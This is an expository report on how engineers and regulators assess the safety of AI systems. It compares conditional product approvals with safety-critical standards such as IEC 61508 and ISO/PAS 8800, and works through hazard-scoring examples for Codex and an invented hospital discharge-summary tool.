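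British nuclear regulators can review a whole reactor design before anyone has chosen a site. In the Generic Design Assessment, the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the environmental regulators examine the design against an assumed range of site conditions, including earthquakes, floods and air temperature. A successful review does not permit construction, and the company that wants to operate the reactor still needs a site licence and environmental permits. It also has to show that the real site falls within the assumed range or deal with the differences.

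Chemical classification is the most general of these practices. Under the United Nations system for classifying and labelling chemicals, a substance goes into the most severe category for poisoning by mouth if a dose of 5 milligrams or less per kilogram of body weight kills half the animals in a test. The category is the same whether a factory keeps the substance in sealed pipes or a family keeps it under the sink. But classification identifies the harm a substance can cause without approving the substance, and whoever assesses a particular use must judge how likely that harm is. The EU's chemicals law therefore requires suppliers of many hazardous substances to describe safe conditions for particular uses, and requires businesses that buy them to check that those conditions cover their own use.

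| Product | What somebody accepts in advance | Main conditions | Who checks them later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft engine, under US rules | The engine design meets the engine rules | The aircraft has the assumed safety devices, and people follow the manuals | The aircraft maker and the FAA office handling that aircraft |
| Car part, under ISO 26262 | The part meets the safety requirements its supplier assumed | The real car matches the supplier's assumptions | The carmaker, or another firm that combines the parts |
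| Compliant item, under IEC 61508 | The component meets stated parts of the standard | The plant stays within the safety manual's limits | The firm building the protective system |
| Railway equipment, under EN 50129 | The product, or a standard way of applying it, is safe enough for reuse | The project meets the conditions in the earlier safety cases | The team and assessors for the specific railway |
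| Reactor, under the UK's Generic Design Assessment | The design is suitable for a British site not yet chosen | The site falls within the assumed range | The future operator and the regulators |
| Chemical, under the UN system | The substance has certain hazardous properties, with no finding that it is safe | None, because the classification does not depend on use | The employer or other user |

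### The cost of leaving the use open

A supplier that assesses its product in advance takes on extra work. The car motor that McDermid and colleagues describe was a safety element out of context, so its engineers had to allow for every arrangement of motors.

The arrangement matters because the same motor failure can leave engineers with different hazards to control. If each front wheel has its own motor and one stops, the other keeps pulling and may turn the car to one side. If a single motor drives the rear axle and stops, the car loses power, but both wheels lose it at the same time.

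This is only one project, and McDermid and colleagues do not give figures for the additional work or show that it was wasted. A supplier with ten customers might prefer one difficult analysis to ten easier ones, especially if each customer can reuse most of it. The supplier could also state that the motor is only for rear axles, which would simplify the analysis but lose some customers. Every conditional approval involves this choice between covering more uses and having less to analyse.

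McDermid and colleagues consider the analysis of such a part conceptually similar to capability evaluations of AI models, since both take place before anyone knows the final use. The similarity is limited, because the motor's engineers could ask what each failure would do in each arrangement, but McDermid and colleagues say that AI developers' evaluations largely lack a context of use. A company that receives a model's test scores may therefore have nothing to compare with its product, whereas a carmaker can compare the assumptions it receives with its car.

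### How much of the claim survives

None of these comparisons contradicts Khlaaf's literal claim. In every approval in the table, the assessor knows what the product is supposed to do, even if the aircraft, car, station or site is still unknown. The chemical classification does not need a use, but it is a finding about danger and cannot show that a substance is safe. Six practices cannot prove that no field has approved a product for every purpose, but they include some of the most likely places to find such an approval, and none provides a precedent for calling a general-purpose model safe.

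An engine maker can establish a great deal before anyone designs the aircraft, and its results have official standing. The wider claim, that safety assessors cannot begin until they know the final use, is therefore wrong. Khlaaf and West could accept this without giving up their main argument, because the aircraft maker still has to assess the installation. But even if every use needs its own assessment, that assessment does not have to be completely new.

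Regulators can separate making a generic product from claiming that it is fit for use. Part 21 of the eCFR allows a firm to produce standard replacement parts, such as nuts and bolts, to an established industry specification without getting its own FAA approval. But a firm relying on that exception may not sell a bolt as suitable for installation on a certificated aircraft, even if the bolt is good and thousands of aircraft use bolts like it.

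### Could a foundation model come with a list of assumptions?

The developer of a foundation model could write such a list. The list might include the assumptions that users write in English, that the model cannot send messages or operate equipment, and that a qualified person checks each answer before anyone acts on it. A company building a product could enforce the second assumption by not connecting the model to anything. The third would be harder to guarantee, because a reviewer who has seen 500 correct answers may read the next one less carefully.

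But a conditional approval also includes what the supplier promises if the assumptions hold. An engine maker can promise a certain amount of thrust and estimate how often the engine will fail in dangerous ways. The FAA can list the most serious effects of those failures, which include uncontrolled fire, toxic fumes in the cabin's air supply, strong thrust in the wrong direction and an engine that will not shut down. It can do this because an engine has one main job and affects the aircraft in a limited number of ways.

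A language model affects the rest of a system mainly through text, and the same text can be right in one situation and disastrous in another. A command that deletes every file in a folder can be what one programmer asked for but destroy a year of another's work. If the developer listed "deletes files" as a dangerous failure, it would also be counting many correct answers as failures. It also could not promise an error rate without choosing a task. The developer of a foundation model can therefore promise much less than an engine maker can, because the model's function is not fixed in the way an engine's is.

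The developer could try to get around this by publishing a separate promise, with its own assumptions, for each of several hundred tasks. Judging from the motor example, this would quickly become harder than assessing the products people want to build.

The middle layer of the railway standard seems a better pattern to copy. Suppose a company uses a foundation model to build a tool that summarises hospital discharge letters. It doesn't yet know which hospitals will buy the tool, but it knows the task, the kind of document and the likely readers. It can define a dangerous failure, such as leaving out a drug allergy, and measure how often it happens. It can also specify that the tool is for adult patients and that a doctor must compare each summary with the letter. Each hospital would then check whether those conditions fit its patients and staff. The approval would cover only the summarising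 tool, not the foundation model or other products built on it.

Such an approval would also require the model to stay the same, or at least a way to handle changes. The FAA warns that seemingly slight changes to engine components can affect an aircraft's performance and the limits on its installation. It suggests that engine makers coordinate design changes with the affected aircraft makers, and part 21 requires a new certificate if a change is extensive enough to need an almost complete reinvestigation of the product. A new version of the model behind the discharge-letter tool could improve most summaries but omit allergies more often. The tool's maker could test for this only if it knew the developer had changed the model.

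Finally, somebody has to check that the assumptions hold and be able to refuse approval if they don't. An aircraft maker cannot ignore an engine's installation manual, because it has to satisfy the FAA to get a certificate. A two-person company that buys access to a foundation model may have no regulator to satisfy and nobody on its staff who knows how to assess safety. It could ignore a list of assumptions, much as some drivers ignored Tesla's instruction to keep both hands on the wheel.

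## Do existing safety-critical standards already cover AI?

If the two-person company lets its foundation model decide when to shut off the gas to a factory boiler, IEC 61508 already applies. The standard covers any electronic system that shuts off gas to prevent an explosion, whether it uses a neural network or a simple controller. Many safety engineers would therefore say that this case needs no new AI standard. But it is harder to see how the company could comply with IEC 61508.

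### The argument that AI needs no exemption

A functional safety standard applies to a system because of what the system does. If a controller fails to shut off a gas valve, the same people could be hurt whether a programmer wrote its rules or a model learned them from data. If the standard stopped applying to learned rules, a manufacturer could avoid its strictest requirements by replacing a controller that engineers understand with one they don't.

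Khlaaf and West make a similar argument about military AI. They write that safety-critical and defence systems must comply with established assurance frameworks, that foundation models are "no exception", and that the risks of AI systems fall "firmly within the scope of traditional risk frameworks". Engineers have often had to adapt their methods, rather than abandon them, to deal with the hazards of a new technology. Khlaaf and West think established principles would show many AI systems to be too unsafe and insecure for military use, so in their view applying the standards would often keep AI out.

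Khlaaf discusses the same theme in an episode of *Computer Says Kill*, a podcast series from Computer Says Maybe. According to the episode's description, AI companies are redefining and shrinking an established field, and their safety experts are eroding its practices in a rush to get AI into armies and infrastructure.

Peter Ladkin, a system safety specialist at the German engineering firm Causalis, is scornful of the idea that AI needs new standards. In 2021, members of a mailing list for safety engineers discussed a report from the IET, a British engineering institution, which recommended a new functional safety standard. The report's reason, one member pointed out, was that engineers lacked the data to apply the existing standards. Ladkin (2021), in *New IET report*, summarised this as "AI changes everything" and called it "a very unimpressive argument".

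Ladkin's counterexample was NASA, which had flown aircraft under the control of neural networks, with people on board, about 25 years earlier. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) traces the history from 1989, when a DC-10 airliner lost all its aerodynamic controls and its crew steered it to Sioux City, Iowa, by varying engine thrust. NASA then set out to make this easier. By Ladkin's account, a neural network on a similar airliner, the MD-11, converted the pilots' ordinary commands into engine thrust. In the early 2000s, NASA tested a network meant to keep a modified F-15 fighter controllable after damage to its control surfaces. Ladkin says NASA's engineers took care to verify these systems under the agency's existing standards.

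This is good evidence that a neural network can go through an existing safety process. But NASA was approving its own research flights over a thinly populated desert, which is an easier decision than approving an airliner for sale. Each network also had only one task. Engineers knew how the aircraft should respond to a pull on the stick, so they could check the response in large numbers of simulated flights. They could not do the same for a model that might have to answer any question.

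In a later message to the list, *Stuart Russell on AI Safety*, Ladkin (2024) predicted that technical standards, possibly backed by law, would govern AI in safety-related systems as they govern other digital technology. By then, carmakers had been adding AI to such systems for almost two decades. HSE Network (2026), a British trade publication, similarly expects companies in oil and gas, aviation and rail to bring AI into their existing safety management systems.

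### How Khlaaf can hold both views

Khlaaf says that established safety frameworks apply to foundation models, but that there is no standard way to assess "general" safety. These claims are compatible because a model has no safety function until somebody gives it one. If a company uses a model to control a boiler's shut-off, an engineer can identify the hazard, the people nearby and how reliable the shut-off must be, and IEC 61508 applies. The standard does not apply when the same model answers a student's questions about boilers in a chat app, because the model has no safety function there.

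Anyone who argues that existing standards cover AI therefore accepts that safety assessment needs a defined use. The British government takes a similar position on regulation. In February 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan said that Britain favours regulating nearly all AI systems "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a record of written answers.

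### Three things that "cover" can mean

A law can cover something that its test can't be applied to. Suppose a law requires every vehicle to pass a brake test on a set of rollers. A lorry with worn brakes would take the test and fail. A hovercraft might also come under the law, but it couldn't take the test because it has no wheels to put on the rollers.

People who say that a safety standard covers AI may mean that the standard applies to the AI system (*scope*), that engineers can carry out the prescribed steps on it (*method*), or that the system can produce results good enough to comply (*evidence*). Khlaaf, West and Ladkin make a strong case on scope. Their critics mostly question method and evidence, so the two sides can end up arguing about different claims.

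IEC's description of the third edition of IEC 61508 treats artificial intelligence (AI) as a kind of software within the standard's scope. IEC says the edition includes a clarification on AI, which it calls a "software technology class". According to Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, does not mention AI, which they take to mean that carmakers may use it.

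### Can engineers follow the prescribed methods?

IEC 61508 regulates software mainly through how engineers develop it. They first decide how much they depend on a safety function and give it a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. They then consult tables of recommended techniques for each stage of development, with stronger recommendations at higher levels.

Sovrano and Masetti report that the row on AI in these tables marks it as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, because AI may make software harder to understand, predict, test and check against its requirements. They conclude that the standard effectively forbids AI in much critical infrastructure, and that standards for railways, process plants and machinery are just as strict. They expected the conflict with the EU's planned AI law to force a change by 2024, but the 2010 edition is still current.

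IEC 61508 probably does not forbid AI outright. The table row on AI appears to cover only AI that corrects faults while a system is running. Its "not recommended" rating is also weaker than a ban, since a developer can still use the technique by explaining why and getting the assessor to agree. The row does show a distrust of software whose behaviour is hard to predict, and that concern applies to modern neural networks.

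The larger problem is that the tables contain little that works on a trained model. Adler and Klaes (2022) studied this for the German project ExamAI and discussed it at a workshop with industry, accident insurers and standards experts. They concluded in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that it is "hardly possible" to show compliance with a functional safety standard when AI carries out the safety-relevant function. The standards assume that people wrote the program in detail. For example, testers of ordinary software often check that their tests have run every line of code. A single photograph may run nearly every line of an image-recognition network's code, so this check would show almost nothing about how the network handles other photographs.

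Ladkin scorns new standards but agrees with much of this. In the 2024 paper, Ladkin writes that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software, whose inner workings engineers cannot analyse. Standard checks mostly work on older kinds of AI that follow explicit logical rules, but not on machine learning. In 2021, Ladkin had noted that specialists working on the problem thought engineers could add criteria for AI to the existing standards, but cautioned that the specialists might or might not be right. Even their view does not imply that the standards are already sufficient.

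Adler and Klaes doubt that it would work to add new tables listing suitable machine-learning techniques for each SIL, because nobody has stated how effective the old techniques are. IEC 61508 sets numerical failure targets, but engineers apply them to hardware that breaks at random. They treat every software fault as *systematic*, meaning that it lies in the design and causes a failure whenever the same conditions arise. A committee would therefore have no figure for checking whether a new technique for neural networks is as good as code review at SIL 3.

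Adler and Klaes propose an *assurance case* instead, which is the same kind of structured argument as a safety case but can be about properties other than safety. For a system containing a trained model, the developer would argue that:

1. Ordinary software could not reasonably do the job.
2. The rest of the system limits the harm if the model fails.
3. The developer has made dangerous failures of the model as rare as is reasonably practicable.
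4. The remaining failure rate meets a stated target.

For the boiler, the company would probably fail at the first step, since a simple controller can shut off the gas. It would have a better case for a robot that has to recognise people in a busy yard. The method also makes assumptions visible. If an infrared camera detects workers by their body heat, the argument depends on their clothing letting enough heat through, which a factory can check before buying the camera.

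Participants in the ExamAI discussions raised practical objections. Two auditors might judge the same safety argument differently, suppliers might not want to reveal how their products work, and very few people know both safety engineering and data science well. These difficulties are real, and a checklist can be quicker and cheaper, but that does not make a checklist written for ordinary software suitable for a neural network.

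### Can AI produce good enough evidence?

Even with a suitable method, a model might fail too often. A safety function at SIL 4, the strictest level, should fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of models on common classification tasks at one in ten to one in 1,000, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. The figures date from 2022 and vary with the task. Few safety functions need SIL 4, and error rates in that range would fit the bands that Khlaaf and West give for SIL 1 and SIL 2. Some errors are also harmless. For example, a camera system that misclassifies a worker as a forklift may still stop the machine. Since the numerical targets are for hardware, Adler and Klaes are asking trained models to meet a figure that ordinary software has never had to demonstrate. Their point is still valid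 for the most demanding functions, where a model working alone would need far lower error rates.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows mathematically that coarse operating records can lead to "dangerously optimistic" conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. This matters if a developer hopes to make up for a weak method with a long record of safe operation. In the paper's example, a monitor in a self-driving car either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In one set of driving conditions it makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, twice by intervening needlessly and twice by missing a danger. If the company's log recorded only "four failures", an assessor could not tell how many of them were missed dangers.

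Good records can be hard to collect. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, somebody has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise to determine whether the braking was needed. The statistics also assume stable conditions. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a specific software version at signalled city junctions, by day, on dry roads, at 10 to 15 metres per second. Evidence from those conditions is weak support for safety on a motorway at night, just as an average over all of a foundation model's uses is weak evidence about any one of them.

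Les Chambers, who has spent 50 years on safety-critical systems, told the safety mailing list that attempts to write functional safety standards for AI driving systems seemed "fruitless" (*ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, 2025). He argued that nobody fully understands how these systems work, and that the most effective way to reach the highest integrity level is to remove the AI. He saw more promise in Waymo's driverless cars, which carry many sensors and stay within carefully mapped areas.

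Chambers was replying to Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the German sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, who is helping to write one of the new standards. Kindermann said that an engineer who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain taking the risk, but might one day have to explain leaving out an AI system that would have prevented an accident. Kindermann seems to have the better argument for writing standards. If some AI systems do save lives, regulators need a way to tell them from the ones that don't, and a standard could help with that even if most systems fail it.

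### What the AI supplements add

Standards bodies have mostly followed the course that Ladkin described in 2021 and added AI documents to existing standards. The most general one so far is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually cited as TR 5469. It deals with three ways of using AI:

- AI can be part of the safety function, like a camera system that stops a saw when it sees a hand.
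- A conventional safety function can protect people from equipment that AI controls, such as a speed limiter on a self-steering forklift.
- Engineers can use AI to design or develop a safety function, for example by having a language model draft the code for an alarm.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no requirements. Ladkin also argues that its description of an AI system does not fit the neural networks that NASA flew. The report describes a model that holds knowledge and an ordinary algorithm that consults it, for instance to make a prediction. In NASA's aircraft, the network was part of the controller, which sent commands to the engines, the control surfaces or both. A safety engineer who followed the report's advice to treat the algorithm much like ordinary software would be treating the most dangerous part of the system that way. Ladkin considers only this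 kind of system, but he had used it to show that existing standards work.

ISO and IEC are now developing a successor with requirements, TS 22440. According to BSI, a joint group of AI specialists and functional safety specialists is writing it. The German standards body DIN says on its page for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, that engineers should use the requirements together with the functional safety standards that apply to their product. TS 22440 will therefore not replace IEC 61508 or remove the need to identify a safety function. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project page, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

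Carmakers have a more specific document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which covers the evidence a manufacturer needs to argue that a vehicle containing AI is safe. It works alongside ISO 26262, which deals with faults, and ISO 21448, which deals with systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera that cannot see through fog. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how engineers derive requirements for the AI under ISO/PAS 8800. They start from what the vehicle function must do and the AI's safety requirements, define the range of inputs the AI will receive, and analyse how it might fail. They also add requirements when problems appear on the road. The paper's example is software that detects whether a car is inside the area where it may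 drive itself, so its engineers know from the start what the software must do and which mistake would be dangerous.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case and for continued testing of its claims after launch. Engineers attach *safety performance indicators* to the claims and assumptions in the safety case. For example, if a delivery robot's maker assumes that the robot will meet a wheelchair user on at most one trip in 1,000, the operator can count the trips on which this happens and reopen the safety case if the rate is higher. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, cites the standard's third edition.

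Aviation has moved more slowly. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have a joint group working on a process for approving machine learning in aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for machine learning applications. Adler and Klaes observed in 2022 that this guidance did not explicitly mention assurance cases, even though a NASA report had called them the most suitable way to assure increasingly autonomous systems.

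CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment to the European standard for railway software, also adds guidance on AI and machine learning.

| Document | Applies to | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Any industry | Published in January 2024, as guidance only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Any industry | Part 3 in committee draft in April |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Any industry | Expected in early 2027 |
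| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Published |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous vehicles and other products | In its third edition |
| Amendment to EN 50716 | Railway software | Draft sent out for comment in April, with publication planned for April 2027 |

Carmakers can already use ISO/PAS 8800 to decide what kind of evidence they need, but they do not yet have an agreed set of measurements for producing it. A new ISO project on evaluation methods and metrics began in June 2026, according to DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

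### A worked case: estimating a battery's charge

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, tested ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 together on a small AI component that uses the voltage, current and temperature of an electric car's battery to estimate its remaining charge. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery and overheat it. The worst result the researchers consider is the battery releasing gas into the passenger compartment.

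The system was first divided between ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. ISO 26262 covers the complete vehicle function and all conventional parts, including ordinary software that prepares data for the model. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model and the AI system around it. This division lets engineers keep using familiar methods on most of the car.

They then put the model in a *safety cage*. A simple monitor that contains no AI reads the voltage and temperature, and blocks the model's estimate when using it could lead to dangerous overheating. Engineers can develop the monitor to a high integrity level because it is simple. Unless the monitor can catch every dangerous failure, the model must still meet some safety requirements of its own.

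The researchers treated the AI component as a sensor and applied ISO 26262's list of common sensor failures to it. Its output might go out of range, be off by a constant amount, oscillate, or stick at a plausible value. They assigned each failure to the monitor or the model and identified where the model would need tests from ISO/PAS 8800.

The researchers tested an existing neural network that estimates a battery's charge from 300 successive readings, trained on data from one type of battery cell at room temperature. A computer stores each reading as 64 binary digits. The researchers fixed one digit at 0 or 1 for an entire discharge of the battery and compared the network's estimates with those it made from the correct data. They did this with both values for 62 of the 64 digits in each of the three inputs, a total of 372 combinations.

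Most of the digits affect only the fine detail of a number, and faults in them mattered less and less towards the end. The serious errors came from the few digits that set the number's scale. The inputs ran from zero to one, and fixing the last of the scale digits at 1 doubles any reading between a half and one. Faults in the voltage disturbed the estimates most, followed by current and then temperature. When the researchers fixed digits at 1, each input had its largest effect in a different part of the discharge:

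| Input | Digit with the largest effect | Charge remaining when the effect was largest |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 11th | Below about 44 per cent |
| Current | 12th | Above about 73 per cent |
| Temperature | 12th | Below about 33 per cent |

Fixing digits at 0 changed the temperature data more than the other inputs, but the temperature faults changed the estimates least. An engineer who ranked the faults by how badly they corrupted the data would have misjudged which ones affected the estimates most. A conventional review of the inputs could have missed this, which is a reason to add AI-specific tests to ISO 26262.

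Skoglund and colleagues conclude that the monitor needs to detect faults like these, but they did not test whether it does. Some should be easy to catch, such as a reading that doubles from 0.7 to 1.4, which a few lines of ordinary code could reject as outside the permitted range. A voltage reading that sticks at a believable value is more worrying. The monitor also uses voltage, so if it and the model get the reading from the same faulty sensor, both could be misled.

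The measurements also fit the hazard only loosely. The researchers calculated the size of the errors but did not separate underestimates from overestimates, although underestimates are the main danger. Their data came from discharging batteries, whereas overcharging happens when the car is plugged in. They believe the results are illustrative for charging as well. They did not set a maximum acceptable error, so the component could neither pass nor fail. The study shows that engineers can apply much of the combined method to a narrow AI component, but not that this component is safe enough to put in a car.

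### Do any of these documents deal with language models?

The battery component turns three kinds of measurement into one percentage, and engineers know which direction of error is dangerous. The other examples in this literature, such as recognising a person or detecting the edge of a permitted area, are similarly narrow. Ladkin states that the AI systems in his paper on TR 5469 are not large language models. In his message to the mailing list the same year, he complained that many colleagues could not tell the networks NASA used for flight control from the technology behind ChatGPT, although some were lecturing on AI and functional safety.

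The official scopes differ on language models. BSI says that Part 3 of TS 22440 applies to all types of AI technology unless it specifies otherwise, and that it covers machine learning in detail. A language model would therefore be in scope, though the examples may not help anyone assess one. In June, ISO (2026) published guidance on applying ISO 14971, the main risk management standard for medical devices, to machine learning. The guidance excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI.

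Despite the exclusion, ISO 14971 still applies to a device with a language model, as it does to medical devices in general. The manufacturer has to identify hazards and control the risks, but without the guidance that ISO has given to makers of other machine-learning devices. Existing standards therefore cover the device, but the manufacturer largely has to decide how to meet them.

A manufacturer could try to avoid the problem with a safety cage. For example, if a language model suggests settings for a drug pump, a simple limiter can reject any dose above the drug's maximum. But a dose below the maximum can still be wrong for a particular patient, and the limiter would let it through. The cage works best when an engineer can describe the dangerous outputs in advance with a simple rule. That is hard to do for much of what people want from language models, so safety would still depend partly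 on the model.

Ladkin offers a more direct test for AI systems that answer queries. Engineers need to know which queries the rest of the system will send and whether they can argue that the model answers them accurately. They could at least begin to collect evidence for a pump that always sends its dose query in the same format, but they could not list the queries for an assistant that accepts any question.

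Researchers are developing measurements that might eventually help assess language models that take actions. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) measures how often a model acts unsafely, whether it asks for confirmation before acting, and whether a person can interrupt it. According to the paper, the framework is not a functional safety standard, but such measurements could contribute to a functional safety analysis. For the model in the boiler room, an engineer would first have to decide which actions are unsafe. Shutting off the gas is usually the safe choice, but it may not be if the boiler heats a hospital in January.

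## How would a foundation model be assessed for one defined use?

Suppose a hospital wants a foundation model to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what treatment the patient had and which medicines to continue. A pharmacist checks the medicines in each draft, and a doctor signs it. The hospital and its figures are invented, but the procedure is the one Khlaaf recommends. The hospital describes the use, lists the hazards and scores each one. It then adds safeguards and scores the hazards again, repeating this until no undesirable risk is left.

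### Describing the use

Khlaaf borrows the *operational design domain* (ODD) from automated driving. It is a description of the conditions under which a system is designed to work properly, such as certain kinds of road, weather and times of day. The European aviation regulator, EASA, has extended the idea to any AI-based system, according to Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. Khlaaf's version for AI has five categories:

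| Category | What the assessor describes |
|---|---|
| Application | The field in which people will use the system, such as health, law or finance |
| Users and agents | Everyone involved, including people who use the system, people it makes judgements about, people whose data it uses, and people who check its output |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm could arise or spread, such as the training data, the model, a sensor or the user's screen |
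| Protected characteristics | Age, race, disability and other characteristics that often lead to unequal treatment |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose, such as data, money, equipment or staff |

The assessor works through combinations of these categories and asks what could go wrong, even in categories that seem to pose no risk. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data under-represent some groups of patients. The application is health, the vector is the training data, the protected characteristic is race, and the possible effect is a missed cancer on darker skin. An assessor who looked only at overall accuracy could overlook this.

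For the second category, the hospital must state the role of each human checker. Khlaaf lists correcting errors and being accountable as separate roles. The pharmacist corrects doses, but the doctor may sign 30 letters at the end of a shift without rereading them. If the hospital counted that signature as a second check on the dose, it would overestimate its protection against dosing errors.

These categories are much looser than a typical ODD for driving. A car can measure whether it is travelling below 50 kilometres an hour, but "human health" covers both a hospital pharmacy and a fitness app. Khlaaf encourages assessors to add finer categories, and the hospital would need them. The hospital might limit the use to English summaries for patients on general wards whose medicines are all already in the electronic prescribing record.

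Even a detailed list can miss how conditions affect one another. Christensen and colleagues give the example of an aircraft's landing speed, which depends on the weather and visibility. They say experts often cannot define such relationships in advance, which leaves many ODDs incomplete. In the hospital, a dose that is safe for most adults may be too high for someone with failing kidneys, so listing the permitted range of doses would not be enough.

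A narrow description of the use can also let the builder remove some hazards immediately. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that a medical advice system has no need to ask its language model how to make chemical weapons. Its builder can therefore block such requests without making the product less useful.

### How OpenAI scored the hazards of a code-writing model

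Khlaaf's scoring method comes from earlier work at OpenAI on Codex, a language model that writes computer code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) included some early findings, and Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues set out the full method in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022).

The team tested what Codex could do before analysing its hazards. Analysts usually know roughly what a machine can do and how it fails, but nobody knew this for Codex. The tests showed that it could handle relationships between two or three variables in a program but struggled with four or more. It also failed to write correct code for processes that run at the same time and have to coordinate. The team used these results to estimate how likely each hazard was.

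They gave each hazard a severity from 1 to 4 and a likelihood from A to E, adapting both scales from MIL-STD-882E. The combination is the *hazard risk index*. For example, 2B means critical and probable. A table then says what to do about each combination:

| | 1. Catastrophic | 2. Critical | 3. Major | 4. Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Frequent | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable after review |
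| B. Probable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable after review |
| C. Occasional | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable |
| D. Remote | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable after review | Acceptable |
| E. Improbable | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review | Acceptable |

"Unacceptable" means that the company must stop operations and fix the problem at once. "Undesirable" means that senior managers must decide whether to accept the risk. Three simplified examples show how the team used the index:

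| Hazard | Before | Some of the controls | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex helps someone build a dangerous aerospace or weapons system | 1E | Limits on the number of requests and on complex output | 3E |
| Codex writes code that encodes bias | 2B | Usage policies, blocked outputs and better training data | 2C |
| Codex adds more bugs to code that already has some | 2B | Security analysis tools and targeted training | 2C |

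In the last two examples, the controls move the hazard from "unacceptable" to "undesirable", so managers could choose to go ahead. But Khlaaf and colleagues say it is still an open question how much each control lowers the index, so the scores in the last column are forecasts.

The weapons example is odd because the controls lower its severity from catastrophic to major. Limiting requests would make a weapon harder to build, but the weapon would be just as deadly if somebody succeeded. The severity scale is also loose. It rates "direct harm" as catastrophic and defines direct harm to include abusive text that makes someone suffer, so, read literally, it puts an insult in the same category as a death.

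Khlaaf and West later objected to AI companies deciding for themselves how much risk is tolerable. The same objection applies to this table, because a team at OpenAI chose both its scores and its cut-offs.

The analysis had no single defined use either. It started from a programming interface through which customers could use Codex for many purposes, and its example about bias covers "all usages". This shows that a developer can identify hazards before it knows what its customers will build. But a customer can learn little about its own risk from a single score of 2B for all uses. Khlaaf wrote in 2023 that it was unclear how to apply the earlier method across many applications, and proposed the ODD partly to solve this problem.

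### Filling in the hospital's hazard table

Suppose the model writes 200 summaries a day, each with one dose, and gets one dose in 1,000 wrong. It then makes an error every five days on average. If the pharmacist catches 90 per cent of these errors, a wrong dose reaches a patient about every 50 days, or roughly seven times a year. Bloomfield and Rushby report a similar kind of error in OpenAI's speech-to-text system, Whisper, which can add phrases to its transcripts. In medical records, these additions can produce incorrect lists of prescribed drugs.

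The index depends on the likelihood of harm as well as of error. If one in 100 of the wrong doses that reach patients were fatal, there would be a death about every 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years. If the hospital planned to use the tool for ten years, the chance of at least one death would be about 52 per cent. This fits MIL-STD-882E's description of an "occasional" event as one that is likely to occur at some time in an item's life, so the score is 1C, which is unacceptable.

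The hospital therefore adds an ordinary computer program that compares each dose in the draft with the prescribing record and blocks the draft if they differ. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of wrong doses, and the pharmacist still catches 90 per cent of the rest. A wrong dose would then reach a patient about every 1,000 days, and a death would occur about every 270 years. The chance of a death in ten years falls to about 3.6 per cent. "Remote", which the standard describes as unlikely but possible, now seems the best fit, and the score becomes 1D.

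| Field | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard source | System design |
| Hazard | The summary gives the wrong dose |
| Trigger | A doctor changed the dose during the stay, and the model copies the old one from the notes |
| Application | Health, specifically discharge from general wards |
| Users and agents | The pharmacist, the doctor who signs, the family doctor and the patient |
| Vector | Input data and the trained model |
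| Protected characteristic | Age, because children's doses often depend on their weight |
| Assets | Patient records |
| Worst effect | Death |
| Index before the safeguard | 1C, unacceptable |
| Safeguard | A program compares each dose with the prescribing record |
| Index after the safeguard | 1D, undesirable, so senior managers decide |

The recalculated score looks precise, but it depends on how the hospital defines likelihood. MIL-STD-882E describes the levels in words and has separate descriptions for a single item and for a whole fleet. It also says that "improbable" generally means less than one in a million. Khlaaf's range for "occasional" is one in 1,000 to one in ten. Applied to the same tool, these definitions give different answers:

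| How the hospital counts deaths | Before the safeguard | After the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital over ten years, using the standard's descriptions | 1C, unacceptable | 1D, undesirable |
| One hospital over ten years, using Khlaaf's range | 1A or 1B, unacceptable | 1C, unacceptable |
| Each summary separately | 1D, undesirable | 1E, acceptable after review |
| 100 similar hospitals over ten years, using the fleet descriptions | 1B, unacceptable | 1C, unacceptable |

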